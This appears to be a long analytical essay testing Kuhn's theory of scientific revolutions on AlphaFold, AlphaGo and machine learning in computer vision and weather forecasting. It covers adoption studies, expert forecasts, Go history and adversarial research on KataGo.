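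The organisers built the 2026 contest around these weaknesses. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and selects the best of their structures. Mao and Yang give only rankings, which don't show whether anyone has got past the plateau.

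### What biologists did next

Hill and Stein looked for the decline in experiments that would be expected if predictions could replace them. They examined 61,638 experimental structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, and found that the rate of deposits did not fall after July 2021, when DeepMind released its first large set of predictions. More than 60 per cent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so experimenters were not just finishing old projects. Hill and Stein caution that some experimenters may simply prefer to keep doing what they are trained to do.

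AlphaFold did change how they work. Most of these structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystallised protein and reconstruct its shape from the resulting pattern. The reconstruction is much easier if they start from a similar structure, which is called molecular replacement. Until 2021 the starting structure had to come from an earlier experiment, and in practice its protein had to share at least 30 per cent of its sequence with the new one. Proteins with such a relative were about 40 percentage points more likely to be solved by molecular replacement than those without one. By early 2024 the gap had fallen below ten points. When researchers used molecular replacement to solve a protein without such a relative and named their starting structure, it was an AlphaFold prediction in more than half of cases.

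AlQuraishi expected crystallographers to benefit at first, but he expected demand for their work to fall after three to five years. Hill and Stein's data end too early to test the second prediction.

Hill and Stein then asked whether AlphaFold had changed which proteins other biologists study. They followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and left out papers that reported structures. About 8 per cent of the proteins already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little to what biologists knew about them. For the rest it was often the first structure anyone had seen. Solved proteins had far more papers to begin with, so Hill and Stein compared growth rates and not numbers of papers. If *U* is the number of papers about unsolved proteins and *S* the number about solved ones, the relative increase is

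(*U* after / *U* before) / (*S* after / *S* before) − 1.

In an invented example, papers about solved proteins rise from 1,000 a year to 1,100, and papers about unsolved proteins rise from 100 to 134. Papers about unsolved proteins have then increased by about 22 per cent relative to papers about solved ones (1.34/1.10 − 1). Hill and Stein's real estimates were between 16 and 25 per cent, depending on how they counted papers about more than one protein, and reached 35 to 40 per cent by 2024.

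This comparison assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold, which is reasonable because they had done so before 2021. Papers about unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, though only about 2 per cent of all the papers did. Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research, where chemists test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They suggest that chemists need to know what a protein does in a disease before its shape is much use to them.

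Researchers disagree about whether experimenters also moved towards unfamiliar proteins. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) studied 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank. It counted a structure as novel if nobody had deposited a structure of a closely similar protein more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year but levelled off after AlphaFold 2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend.

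That figure depends heavily on assuming that the decline would have continued. A fall of 1.2 points a year for three and a half years comes to 4.2 points, almost the whole gap. Sun and colleagues also found that papers citing AlphaFold covered 38.3 per cent more novel proteins than other papers from the same period. But researchers who have already chosen an unfamiliar protein have more reason to use AlphaFold, so the difference doesn't show that AlphaFold led them to it.

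Mohnen and Gans (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 had predicted with high confidence. For a fully covered protein, they estimate that total deposits rose by 41 per cent and follow-up structures of already solved proteins by 64 per cent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common. They think AlphaFold deepened knowledge of familiar proteins, which could leave later AI systems with less varied training data.

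Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so they would miss any change that affected all proteins equally. Sun and colleagues compare the whole field with its own past, so they could mistake some other change after 2021 for an effect of AlphaFold. These differences don't remove the conflict, because Sun and colleagues found that the decline in novelty had stopped mainly among well-predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures.

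*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists. Those who built on it submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures, and their structures tended to be less like known ones, but they published only 2.5 per cent more papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out that other differences between the groups, such as resources, explain these results. This is a serious possibility, because a study by Yu, cited by Hill and Stein, found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. Hassabis and colleagues describe the result as a rise of over 40 per cent in "novel" structures, but the figure covers all the experimental structures submitted by researchers who built on AlphaFold 2.

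### Can an opaque prediction be knowledge?

Biologists now use millions of predicted structures that nobody has checked by experiment, from a program whose reasoning nobody can fully follow. The philosopher Daria Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, presents this as a choice between three plausible claims that can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
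3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, which means that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Zakharova keeps the first two and rejects the third. She thinks AlphaFold has implicitly learned some general principle of folding, and that this principle can be part of scientific knowledge even if no one ever grasps it. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who argues that scientific knowledge is collective, so no individual scientist has to hold it in mind. For Bird, a result counts as knowledge if someone could state it as a claim, if science has ways of filtering out errors, and if further work can build on it.

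Zakharova's argument depends on whether AlphaFold has learned such a principle, which she mostly assumes. AlphaFold 2 becomes much less accurate when it has few related sequences, whereas a real protein folds without any information about related proteins. This suggests that much of AlphaFold's success comes from evolutionary data. However, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued in 2022 that the network has learned something like a physical energy function and needs the related sequences mainly to find roughly the right shape. If they are right, Zakharova's assumption is more plausible, but their work also suggests that researchers can find out some of what the network has learned, so the principle may not be strongly opaque.

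It seems simpler to reject the second claim and accept that testing can justify trust in a method. Zakharova disagrees and compares AlphaFold's reliability to lottery odds. Someone who knows that only one ticket in a million wins still doesn't know that her own ticket will lose. The comparison is fair for fine details, since about a tenth of even the most confident placements are meaningfully wrong. It is less convincing for a protein's overall fold, which AlphaFold rarely gets wrong when it has enough related sequences. A biologist can reasonably claim to know the fold from a confident prediction without claiming to know the position of every amino acid.

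A prediction is still not an explanation. Zakharova accepts that AI may widen the gap between scientific knowledge and understanding. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, doubts that a simple theory of folding was ever available. Newton could ignore the atoms in a planet, but a protein's shape depends on many small forces between atoms that all matter at once. If Winsberg is right, there was no simple explanation for AlphaFold's designers to miss.

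### The six claims

The field had a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Its members shared a test, a score, an archive of solved examples, and a routine of predicting contacts and feeding them into a complicated folding program. AlQuraishi called this routine a paradigm, and wrote that much of the resistance to his own end-to-end system arose because it folded the protein directly, without the usual search through many candidate shapes.

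A crisis is much harder to find. Progress had stalled in the years before 2012, but academic groups revived it with coevolution and deep learning before DeepMind arrived, and by 2018 the field was improving faster than it had for years. Specialists did voice discontent, which Kuhn listed as a symptom of crisis, and AlQuraishi called AlphaFold's win an indictment of academic science. But they voiced it after the win, and they complained about secrecy and incentives, not about whether their methods could ever work. Kuhn allowed that a new paradigm can arrive early in a crisis, but even that doesn't cover this case, because here the new method caused the alarm.

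Jumper fits Kuhn's description of the innovator better, although the problem he was immersed in was not in crisis.

DeepMind entered the specialists' own contest, and the specialists accepted the result. AlQuraishi wrote that the result would not have been nearly as convincing anywhere else. Because the two sides agreed on standards, they could settle the contest by counting solutions, as Kuhn had allowed. The argument over whether AlphaFold "solved" the problem is about which problems count, and it resembles the complaint of Newton's contemporaries that he had not explained attraction. But many of them rejected his dynamics for that reason, whereas AlphaFold's critics mostly accept its predictions as useful and object to what people say about them.

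The specialists changed their minds within days, and the CASP organisers now attribute the advances since 2020 mainly to AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. In 2026 they arranged for contestants to receive large sets of AlphaFold-based models of complexes. No prominent specialist seems to have held out as the Abbé Nollet did. Experimenters took up AlphaFold more gradually. Sun and colleagues found that 20.5 per cent of the structures deposited in 2024 had papers citing AlphaFold 2, and that its use had spread along the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. This gradual uptake is weak support for Kuhn, because experimenters who have not needed AlphaFold are not resisting it.

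There are some signs of rewritten history. The anniversary article by Hassabis and colleagues goes straight from half a century of struggle to DeepMind's success, leaving out the academics who worked out how to use coevolution and first applied deep learning to it. But this is a company's account of its own product, and specialists such as Lupas and colleagues still describe the earlier work in detail. Better evidence would be a change in which older papers specialists cite, but none of the studies of AlphaFold's effects described here measured that.

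It is also doubtful that biologists lost an explanation, as a Kuhn loss requires. The best candidate is the energy function in some older programs, which was supposed to apply to every protein and to explain each protein's shape as the one with the lowest energy. AlphaFold 1 instead calculated a separate potential for each protein from related proteins, and AlQuraishi pointed out that this was not an energy in the conventional sense. However, the older programs often predicted the wrong shape, and so often failed to explain the real one. Biologists can also still study how proteins fold, and AlQuraishi recommended the question to academics as one that DeepMind was unlikely to answer soon.

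He was more worried about ideas that nobody would now develop. If the work had taken ten years instead of four, he thought, several laboratories would have published different approaches, some of them useful for other problems. Once DeepMind had a solution, journals had little reason to publish another. Missing out on those ideas could be a real drawback of solving the problem so quickly, but it is not a Kuhn loss, because the field never had them.

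### A finished science?

AlphaFold transformed structure prediction, but the change lacked most of what Kuhn meant by a revolution. The outcome may better fit a brief remark on page 79 of his book about paradigms that seem to solve all their problems. Kuhn wrote that no paradigm does so while it still supports research, and that the very few that seemed to, such as geometrical optics, soon stopped providing research problems and became "tools for engineering".

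Similarly, AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold 2 had blown the core of his field to pieces. He considered nearly everything left on his list to be engineering, meaning that experts know what components they need and only have to find the resources. The exceptions were the process of folding and possibly the prediction of a protein's different shapes. His assessment was largely right for single proteins. Crystallographers now start their own work from predictions, much as opticians use the laws of lenses.

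He was probably too confident about the rest. Predictions of complexes did improve within two years, as he expected, but progress then plateaued, and immune complexes and drug-like molecules remain difficult. The cause may be a shortage of data, since he estimated that about ten times fewer structures were known for complexes than for single proteins. If so, he could still call the remaining work engineering. But the CASP organisers wrote that their main goal for 2026 was to "catalyze breakthroughs" in areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded, which suggests that they still see research problems in those areas.

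## What did AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol overturn?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. AlphaGo changed both the theory of good play that professional players had inherited and the methods that programmers used to make machines play. These two communities had little to do with each other, and the programmers had made their sharpest break with earlier methods ten years before the match.

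### What the players had learned

Professional Go had much of what Kuhn meant by a paradigm. From childhood, future professionals learned model solutions by replaying famous games and memorising joseki, standard corner sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. They also learned general principles, such as that stones on the third line from the edge secure territory while stones on the fourth build influence towards the centre. Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods* translates the traditional Korean name for the highest rank, nine dan, as "the one who entered the realm of gods".

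Players had revised this theory before without computers. In 1933 Go Seigen, aged 19, and Kitani Minoru, aged 24, began paying less attention to the corners and more to the centre in their openings, and many other professionals soon copied them. Both men were young and had trained thoroughly in the old style, so they fit Kuhn's description of innovators well.

### From written rules to random games

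Until 2006 most Go programmers tried to write down what good players know. David Fotland's Many Faces of Go, one of the best programs of the 1990s, relied on a large store of patterns and rules. Chess programs had succeeded by looking many moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions, but this worked badly in Go, partly because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. Scoring a position was even harder. A chess program can start by counting the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether their groups will survive.

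Computer Go progressed slowly. In 1998 Martin Müller, a programmer and strong amateur player, beat the program Many Faces of Go despite giving it a handicap of 29 stones, which it placed before his first move.

The physicist Bernd Brügmann had suggested a different approach in 1993. His program judged a move by playing many more or less random games from that point and counting how often it won. This needs hardly any knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but its play was weak, and few programmers took it up at first. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist who had worked on chess programs and machine learning, combined random games with a search that concentrates on the most promising moves. This is Monte Carlo tree search. In a version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year, the program next tries the move with the highest value of

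*w*/*n* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of simulated games that began with the move, *w* is how many of them it won, *N* is the total for all moves, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 games, move A has won 36 out of 60 and move B has won 5 out of 10. If *c* is 1, A scores about 0.88 and B about 1.18. The program tries B next, because ten games are too few to dismiss it.

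Programs improved quickly after that. In 2008, MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and Fotland won the Computer Olympiad after adding the new search to Many Faces of Go. In 2012, Zen beat a professional with a four-stone handicap. But in 2014 Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, still needed four stones to beat a professional. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, an encyclopedia article, puts the best programs before 2015 at the level of strong amateurs.

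The next advance came from neural networks trained to predict experts' moves. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported a network that chose the expert's move 44 per cent of the time. Within days Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver reported 55 per cent. Their network beat the traditional program GNU Go in 97 per cent of games without looking ahead.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

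Silver, Huang and their colleagues described AlphaGo in *Nature* in January 2016. It had three main parts:

1. The policy network estimates how likely an expert would be to play each possible move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from games on an internet server, and it predicted the expert's move 57 per cent of the time.
2. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the team trained it on positions from complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game are almost the same and share one outcome. The team therefore had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each.
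3. The search uses both networks to look ahead. It explores the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *u* is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours.

The bonus is

*u* = *c* *P* √*N* / (1 + *n*),

where *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* and *n* count simulations as before. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. If the network estimates 0.4 and the simulated game ends in a loss, the position scores (0.4 − 1)/2, or −0.3. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most often.

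The policy network lets the search ignore most of the 250 legal moves, but the search can still try moves the network rates as unlikely. DeepMind set *c* to 5. After 100 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of only 0.005, while one with a probability of 1 in 5 has a bonus of 10. After a million simulations, the unlikely move's bonus grows to 0.5. A long search can therefore find a good move that hardly any expert would consider.

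In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, describes AlphaGo's components as fairly standard, with most of them familiar to her students.

### Who built it

Silver and Huang, the *Nature* paper's two lead authors, were specialists in computer Go. Silver had written his doctoral thesis on it at the University of Alberta, a centre of the field, and had helped to develop the methods behind the Go program MoGo. Huang had written his thesis on Monte Carlo tree search in Go, with Coulom as one of his supervisors. Huang's program Erica won the Go tournament at the 2010 Computer Olympiad. During the match he sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones.

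The AlphaGo team were only partly the outsiders of the popular story. DeepMind was a young company without a long history in computer Go, but it had hired people who had worked on the problem for years, as it later did for its work on proteins. Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet, brought experience of deep learning. Professional players had more reason to regard the team as outsiders, because although Huang was a strong amateur, nobody on the team could have competed with Lee.

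### What experts expected

| When | Who | Forecast or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist and Go player | A computer might need a hundred years to beat humans |
| May 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe ten years, though he disliked making predictions |
| February 2016 | Lee Sedol | He would win 5–0 or 4–1 |
| 8 March 2016, the day before the match | Lee Sedol | He might not win 5–0 |
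| 9 March, after game one | Lee Sedol | His chances were now even |
| 9 March, after game one | Ke Jie, China's top player | AlphaGo might beat Lee, but could not beat Ke |
| 10 March, after game two | Lee Sedol | He had never felt ahead |
| New Year 2017, after losing to AlphaGo online | Ke Jie | No human had come near the truth of Go |

Coulom's estimate seems to have been typical of programmers. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said in 2016 that experts had thought a computer was ten years away from beating a top professional. Some researchers had claimed it would never happen.

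Lee's confidence was more reasonable than it now looks. The only public evidence of AlphaGo's strength was its 5–0 win in October 2015 over Fan Hui, the European champion, who was far weaker than Lee. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* points out that AlphaGo played familiar openings in those games and made visible mistakes. But AlphaGo improved a great deal in the next five months, so Lee faced a much stronger version than the one professionals had judged from the Fan games. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 on the Elo scale and the version that played Lee at 3,739. A gap of 595 points means that the newer version should beat the older one about 97 per cent of the time.

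Opinion changed within days. With the score at 3–1, Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* already called Lee's defeat crushing. The American Go teacher Nate Morse recalled in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz that some players still gave Ke Jie a chance against AlphaGo in May 2017. By then, an updated version had won 60 online games in a row against leading players, including Ke, according to Fortune (2017). Ke lost all three games in May.

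### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo's 37th move in game two was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's on the fourth. Professionals avoided such moves because they let the opponent take solid territory along the side. Michael Redmond, the nine-dan professional commentating in English, said he didn't know whether the move was good or bad, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, who by then was advising DeepMind, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. Lee took more than twelve minutes to answer. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until this move convinced him that the program was creative.

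A core member of the AlphaGo team argues in ASCII.jp's *直感頼みのLLMに 「第37手」は打てるか？* that move 37 came from search, which compares how the game might continue, and not from the machine intuition people often attribute it to. DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This supports the search explanation, since the low estimate came from the part of AlphaGo that most resembled intuition and counted against the move.

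Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. He heads the company that built the program and is judging in hindsight, and AlphaGo might have won with a more ordinary move.

Lee lost the first three games but won the fourth. His 78th move, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones in the centre, was another that the program had rated at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly, but its estimate of its winning chances did not collapse until about eight moves later. It then made several poor moves and resigned. The Chinese professional Gu Li called the wedge a divine move, while Lee said it was the only move he could see. Analysts using stronger programs have since found that it does not work against the best reply.

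AlphaGo's move 37 is famous because it suggested that professionals had ruled out some good moves too early, and Lee's move 78 because it exposed a weakness in a program that most people watching had begun to think was unbeatable.

### Learning without human games

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. It had a single network that estimated both the best move and the winner, and it started by playing at random instead of studying human games. In each position, the program used the network to guide a search, which usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. At the end of each game, DeepMind adjusted the network to reduce

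(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *πₐ* log *pₐ*,

where *v* is the predicted result and *z* the actual one, *pₐ* is the network's probability for move *a*, and *πₐ* is the share of the search devoted to that move. (The full formula also has a small term that discourages overfitting.) The first part teaches the network who wins, and the second teaches it to choose what the search chose. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

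After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had gone undefeated online.

Ke Jie had written at New Year that not a single human had touched the edge of the truth of Go. AlphaGo Zero's training suggests that he was too hard on his profession. Starting from nothing, the program rediscovered several of the corner patterns that professionals used, though it later favored its own variations. It learned about ladders, zigzag chases across the board in which one side keeps threatening to capture, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

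### How professionals play now

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but players could download other strong programs, starting with Leela in February 2017. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 70,000 professional games from before and after Leela's release. It defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. The five most popular patterns of the earlier period quickly fell out of use. The most popular pattern of the later period had almost never appeared before 2017, and soon made up 18.7 per cent of the total.

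Players also became more alike. For years, the four most common patterns had made up 8 to 13 per cent of the total, but their share rose to 37 per cent. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of the patterns' shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to a drop from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The study has no comparison group, but these figures had been stable for so long that coincidence is unlikely.

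Players learned more from AI than new patterns to replace the old ones. Morse told Lantz that the main lesson was that a player can leave almost any pattern unfinished if another part of the board matters more.

It is less clear how much better professionals have become. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong program to grade 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Players made significantly better moves after AlphaGo, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin and others, 2020) suggests that players improved because they could observe the programs' reasoning and not just their moves. This would explain why free software mattered more than the match.

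TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive player and blogger, instead reads the same data in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* as evidence that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. The data are hard to interpret partly because average quality can rise when players memorise better openings, even if they judge unfamiliar positions no better than before. The two findings about novelty are easier to reconcile, because players can all adopt the same new openings, which makes their moves both newer than past moves and less varied.

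Lee thinks AI has helped the best players most. In a lecture covered by 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026), he said it had widened the gap between them and everyone else because they use it better. Data from Choi and colleagues give this view some support. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. But these figures show only that the top players' openings had converged more, not that they understood the new moves better.

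A match in July 2026 showed more clearly what the best player has learned. Shin Jinseo, the world number one, played three games with a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a free program that David Wu created. He lost the first and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Morse estimated that the handicap was worth about 18 points and said that another strong program wins roughly 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals with that handicap. In game two, Shin steered play into a huge, complicated corner pattern that he had memorised by studying KataGo's own answers.

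The conditions favoured Shin in other ways too. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that he had five hours, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. KataGo could not calculate during his turns, and Morse thought the organisers had turned down the settings that make it play aggressively in handicap games. The match therefore shows that the gap between humans and programs is still large, but smaller than many people had assumed.

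### Lee's retirement and the tenth anniversary

Soon after the 2016 match, Lee said AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right and had convinced him he needed to study Go more. He retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there would still be an entity he could not defeat. By 2026 his objection had broadened. In an MIT Technology Review article quoted by towforce (2026) in *Article*, a post on a computer chess forum, he said he had learned Go as an art and that copying moves "from an answer key" is not art.

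He has not rejected AI, however. He teaches at a Korean university, and in April 2026 he appeared with Hassabis at an anniversary event in Seoul. Hassabis called move 37 the most incredible moment of the match, according to The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026). In October, Lee Sedol introduced a television series called "Unemployed Lee Se-dol", in which he tries jobs that AI can't yet do, such as washing skyscraper windows (Lee Yoon-seo, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*, 2026).

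### A strategy that beats the programs

Even superhuman Go programs make mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it plays Go badly by normal standards. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the technique and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

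KataGo's developers added examples of the strategy to its training, which blocked the original version but not new ones. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a retrained attacker that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo explored 65,536 positions per move. Newly trained attackers also got past all three kinds of defence the researchers tried. According to Morse, enthusiasts were still collecting positions that KataGo misreads in 2026 to train it on. Shin does not seem to have used the strategy in his match.

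These rings rarely appear in ordinary games, so they don't undermine most of what professionals have learned from AI. But they show that a program can outplay every professional in ordinary games without reliably recognizing something that a decent amateur can see.

### How well Kuhn's claims fit

Professional Go players had a paradigm, but they were not in what Kuhn called a crisis. Nothing in their tournaments suggested that their openings were faulty, and they learned this only from programs that beat them. Go programmers fit Kuhn's pattern better, but in 2006 rather than 2016. By 2006 they had made slow progress for years with a shared approach, and the innovator, Coulom, was fairly new to Go but worked on its central difficulty. By 2016 Silver and Huang were veterans, and AlphaGo combined the tree search of 2006 with networks that academic groups were already testing. AlphaGo was an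 enormous improvement, but hardly a new paradigm for programmers.

Kuhn explained why normal science doesn't test its own foundations by comparing the scientist to a chess player who tries out different moves on a problem. Such attempts, he wrote, are "trials only of themselves, not of the rules of the game". In Go, the professionals' paradigm was their theory of good play, which can change while the rules stay the same, as it did in 1933. A match could therefore overturn that paradigm, though Kuhn's analogy, taken literally, would rule this out because Lee and AlphaGo both followed the rules. The fixed rules do prevent most disagreement about standards, since nobody could say that Lee had really won game two.

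Both communities therefore changed their minds quickly. Fotland adopted Monte Carlo search within two years, and professionals abandoned centuries-old patterns almost as soon as software let them check those patterns. Anyone who refused would have risked losing games. Ke Jie's confidence lasted less than a year. Lee left professional play, but he never denied that the programs were stronger, so he doesn't resemble the Abbé Nollet either.

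Hassabis's anniversary article shows some sign of rewriting history. It describes the combination of deep networks, search and reinforcement learning as an approach that DeepMind pioneered, and doesn't mention Coulom or the academic programs, although the 2016 paper cited them. Gerald Tesauro had already combined a much smaller network, self-play and a short search in a backgammon program in the early 1990s.

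Go is also a better candidate for a Kuhn loss than protein folding. Professionals used to justify moves in words, using principles such as the balance between territory and influence. A program gives a probability of winning, or in KataGo's case a lead in points, and players must work out the reasons themselves. Some of the old explanations defended moves that turned out to be inferior, and teachers like Morse are finding new ones, so this loss may be temporary. Lee also complains that before AI, players "sought something greater" than winning. Whether they should still seek it is harder for a stronger program or a better teacher to answer, because the results of games can't settle it.

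## Did machine learning change other fields in the same way?

Professional Go players and protein structure specialists accepted machine learning almost as soon as it beat them. Computer vision researchers neglected neural networks for years, then adopted them within about two years. Weather forecasters tested machine learning models and soon built their own. Language researchers adopted large language models but still argue about what the models have achieved. In 2026 many mathematicians protested against AI companies, even though they accepted that the companies' models could solve major problems.

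| | Computer vision | Weather forecasting | Language research | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | People designed the features a program looked for | Supercomputers solved physical equations | Statistical programs, usually one per task | People found and wrote proofs |
| Entrants | Machine learning researchers, mostly at universities | Huawei, Nvidia and DeepMind | Google and OpenAI | OpenAI and other AI companies |
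| Deciding result | AlexNet, 2012 | Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, late 2022 | GPT-3 (2020) and ChatGPT (2022) | Navier–Stokes problem, September 2026 |
| Specialists' response | Resistance, then rapid adoption | Tests, then their own versions | Adoption and a bitter dispute | Protest, mostly about aims and credit |
| Outcome | Learned features replaced designed ones | Both methods run side by side | Research centres on large language models | Unsettled in December 2026 |

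### Computer vision

Before 2012, most programs for recognising objects worked in two stages. The first measured features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in each small patch of a picture. The second used a fairly simple statistical method to learn which features went with which objects. Yann LeCun had been training convolutional networks, which learn their own features, since the late 1980s, and banks used them to read cheques. But most vision researchers ignored the networks. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in a 2015 review in *Nature* that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" them until 2012.

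Early that year LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and his angry letter to the organisers became public. The paper described a network that labels every part of a photograph as sky, road, building and so on. According to LeCun, it beat all published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times as fast as its competitors. He was astonished that the reviewers faulted the paper for using a network that learned all its features. A machine learning conference accepted the paper a few months later.

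Authors are poor judges of why their papers are rejected, and the reviewers may have had other reasons. But if LeCun's account is right, the two sides disagreed about standards much as Kuhn described. The reviewers probably expected a vision paper to explain which image features matter and why, whereas a network that learns its features can score well without providing that explanation.

AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that autumn. Programs in the contest sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Each program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winners had error rates of about 28 per cent in 2010 and 26 per cent in 2011. AlexNet's was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. LeCun and colleagues credit this result with the rapid adoption of deep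 learning in computer vision.

Some vision researchers at the contest's workshop still wondered whether the result would carry over to the harder task of finding every object in a picture and marking where it is. Ross Girshick, Jitendra Malik and two other vision specialists at Berkeley, a centre of mainstream research in the field, tested this. In 2014 they reported that a convolutional network had raised the best score on a standard detection test by more than 30 per cent.

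*Paradigmatic Revolutions in Computer Vision*, a 2022 workshop paper, uses Kuhn's vocabulary to describe the field. It says that vision researchers were eager to accept the new models, but argues that deep learning can't fully constitute a paradigm for computer vision. Whether it counts as one depends on which of Kuhn's meanings is used. Deep learning is a general method, also used for speech recognition and Go, so it doesn't supply a theory of what seeing involves. But AlexNet became a paradigm in the narrower sense of a model solution, which students reproduced, modified and used on other problems.

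Other parts of Kuhn's pattern fit less well. Girshick and his colleagues wrote that progress in detection had been slow between 2010 and 2012, with small gains from minor variations on existing methods. But there is little sign that researchers had lost confidence in designed features. LeCun and Hinton were veterans of a neglected school rather than newcomers. They had also started to build their own institutions. According to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), LeCun and Yoshua Bengio created a conference for deep learning in 2012, the year of LeCun's complaint. Kuhn listed specialised journals and societies among the signs that a group has adopted its first paradigm.

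The field's history is also disputed. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, complained in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that the *Nature* review left out important predecessors. He named Oh and Jung, who ran neural networks on graphics processors in 2004, and Weng, who introduced a widely used component of convolutional networks in 1992. Schmidhuber had a stake in the matter because his own group had won image recognition contests before AlexNet. His complaint gives some support to Kuhn's claim that winners simplify the past, although here the winners left out other winners rather than defenders of an old theory.

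### Weather forecasting

Since the 1950s, weather forecasters have divided the atmosphere into a grid of cells and used the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each cell will change over the next few minutes. A computer repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. This method was working well. In 2015, Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated that forecasts had been improving by about a day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

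A neural network can forecast the weather without the equations by learning from past weather. It usually trains on ERA5, a free archive of decades of global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reconstructed by combining observations with a physical model. The network learns to predict the weather six hours ahead. Each prediction then becomes the starting point for the next, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast.

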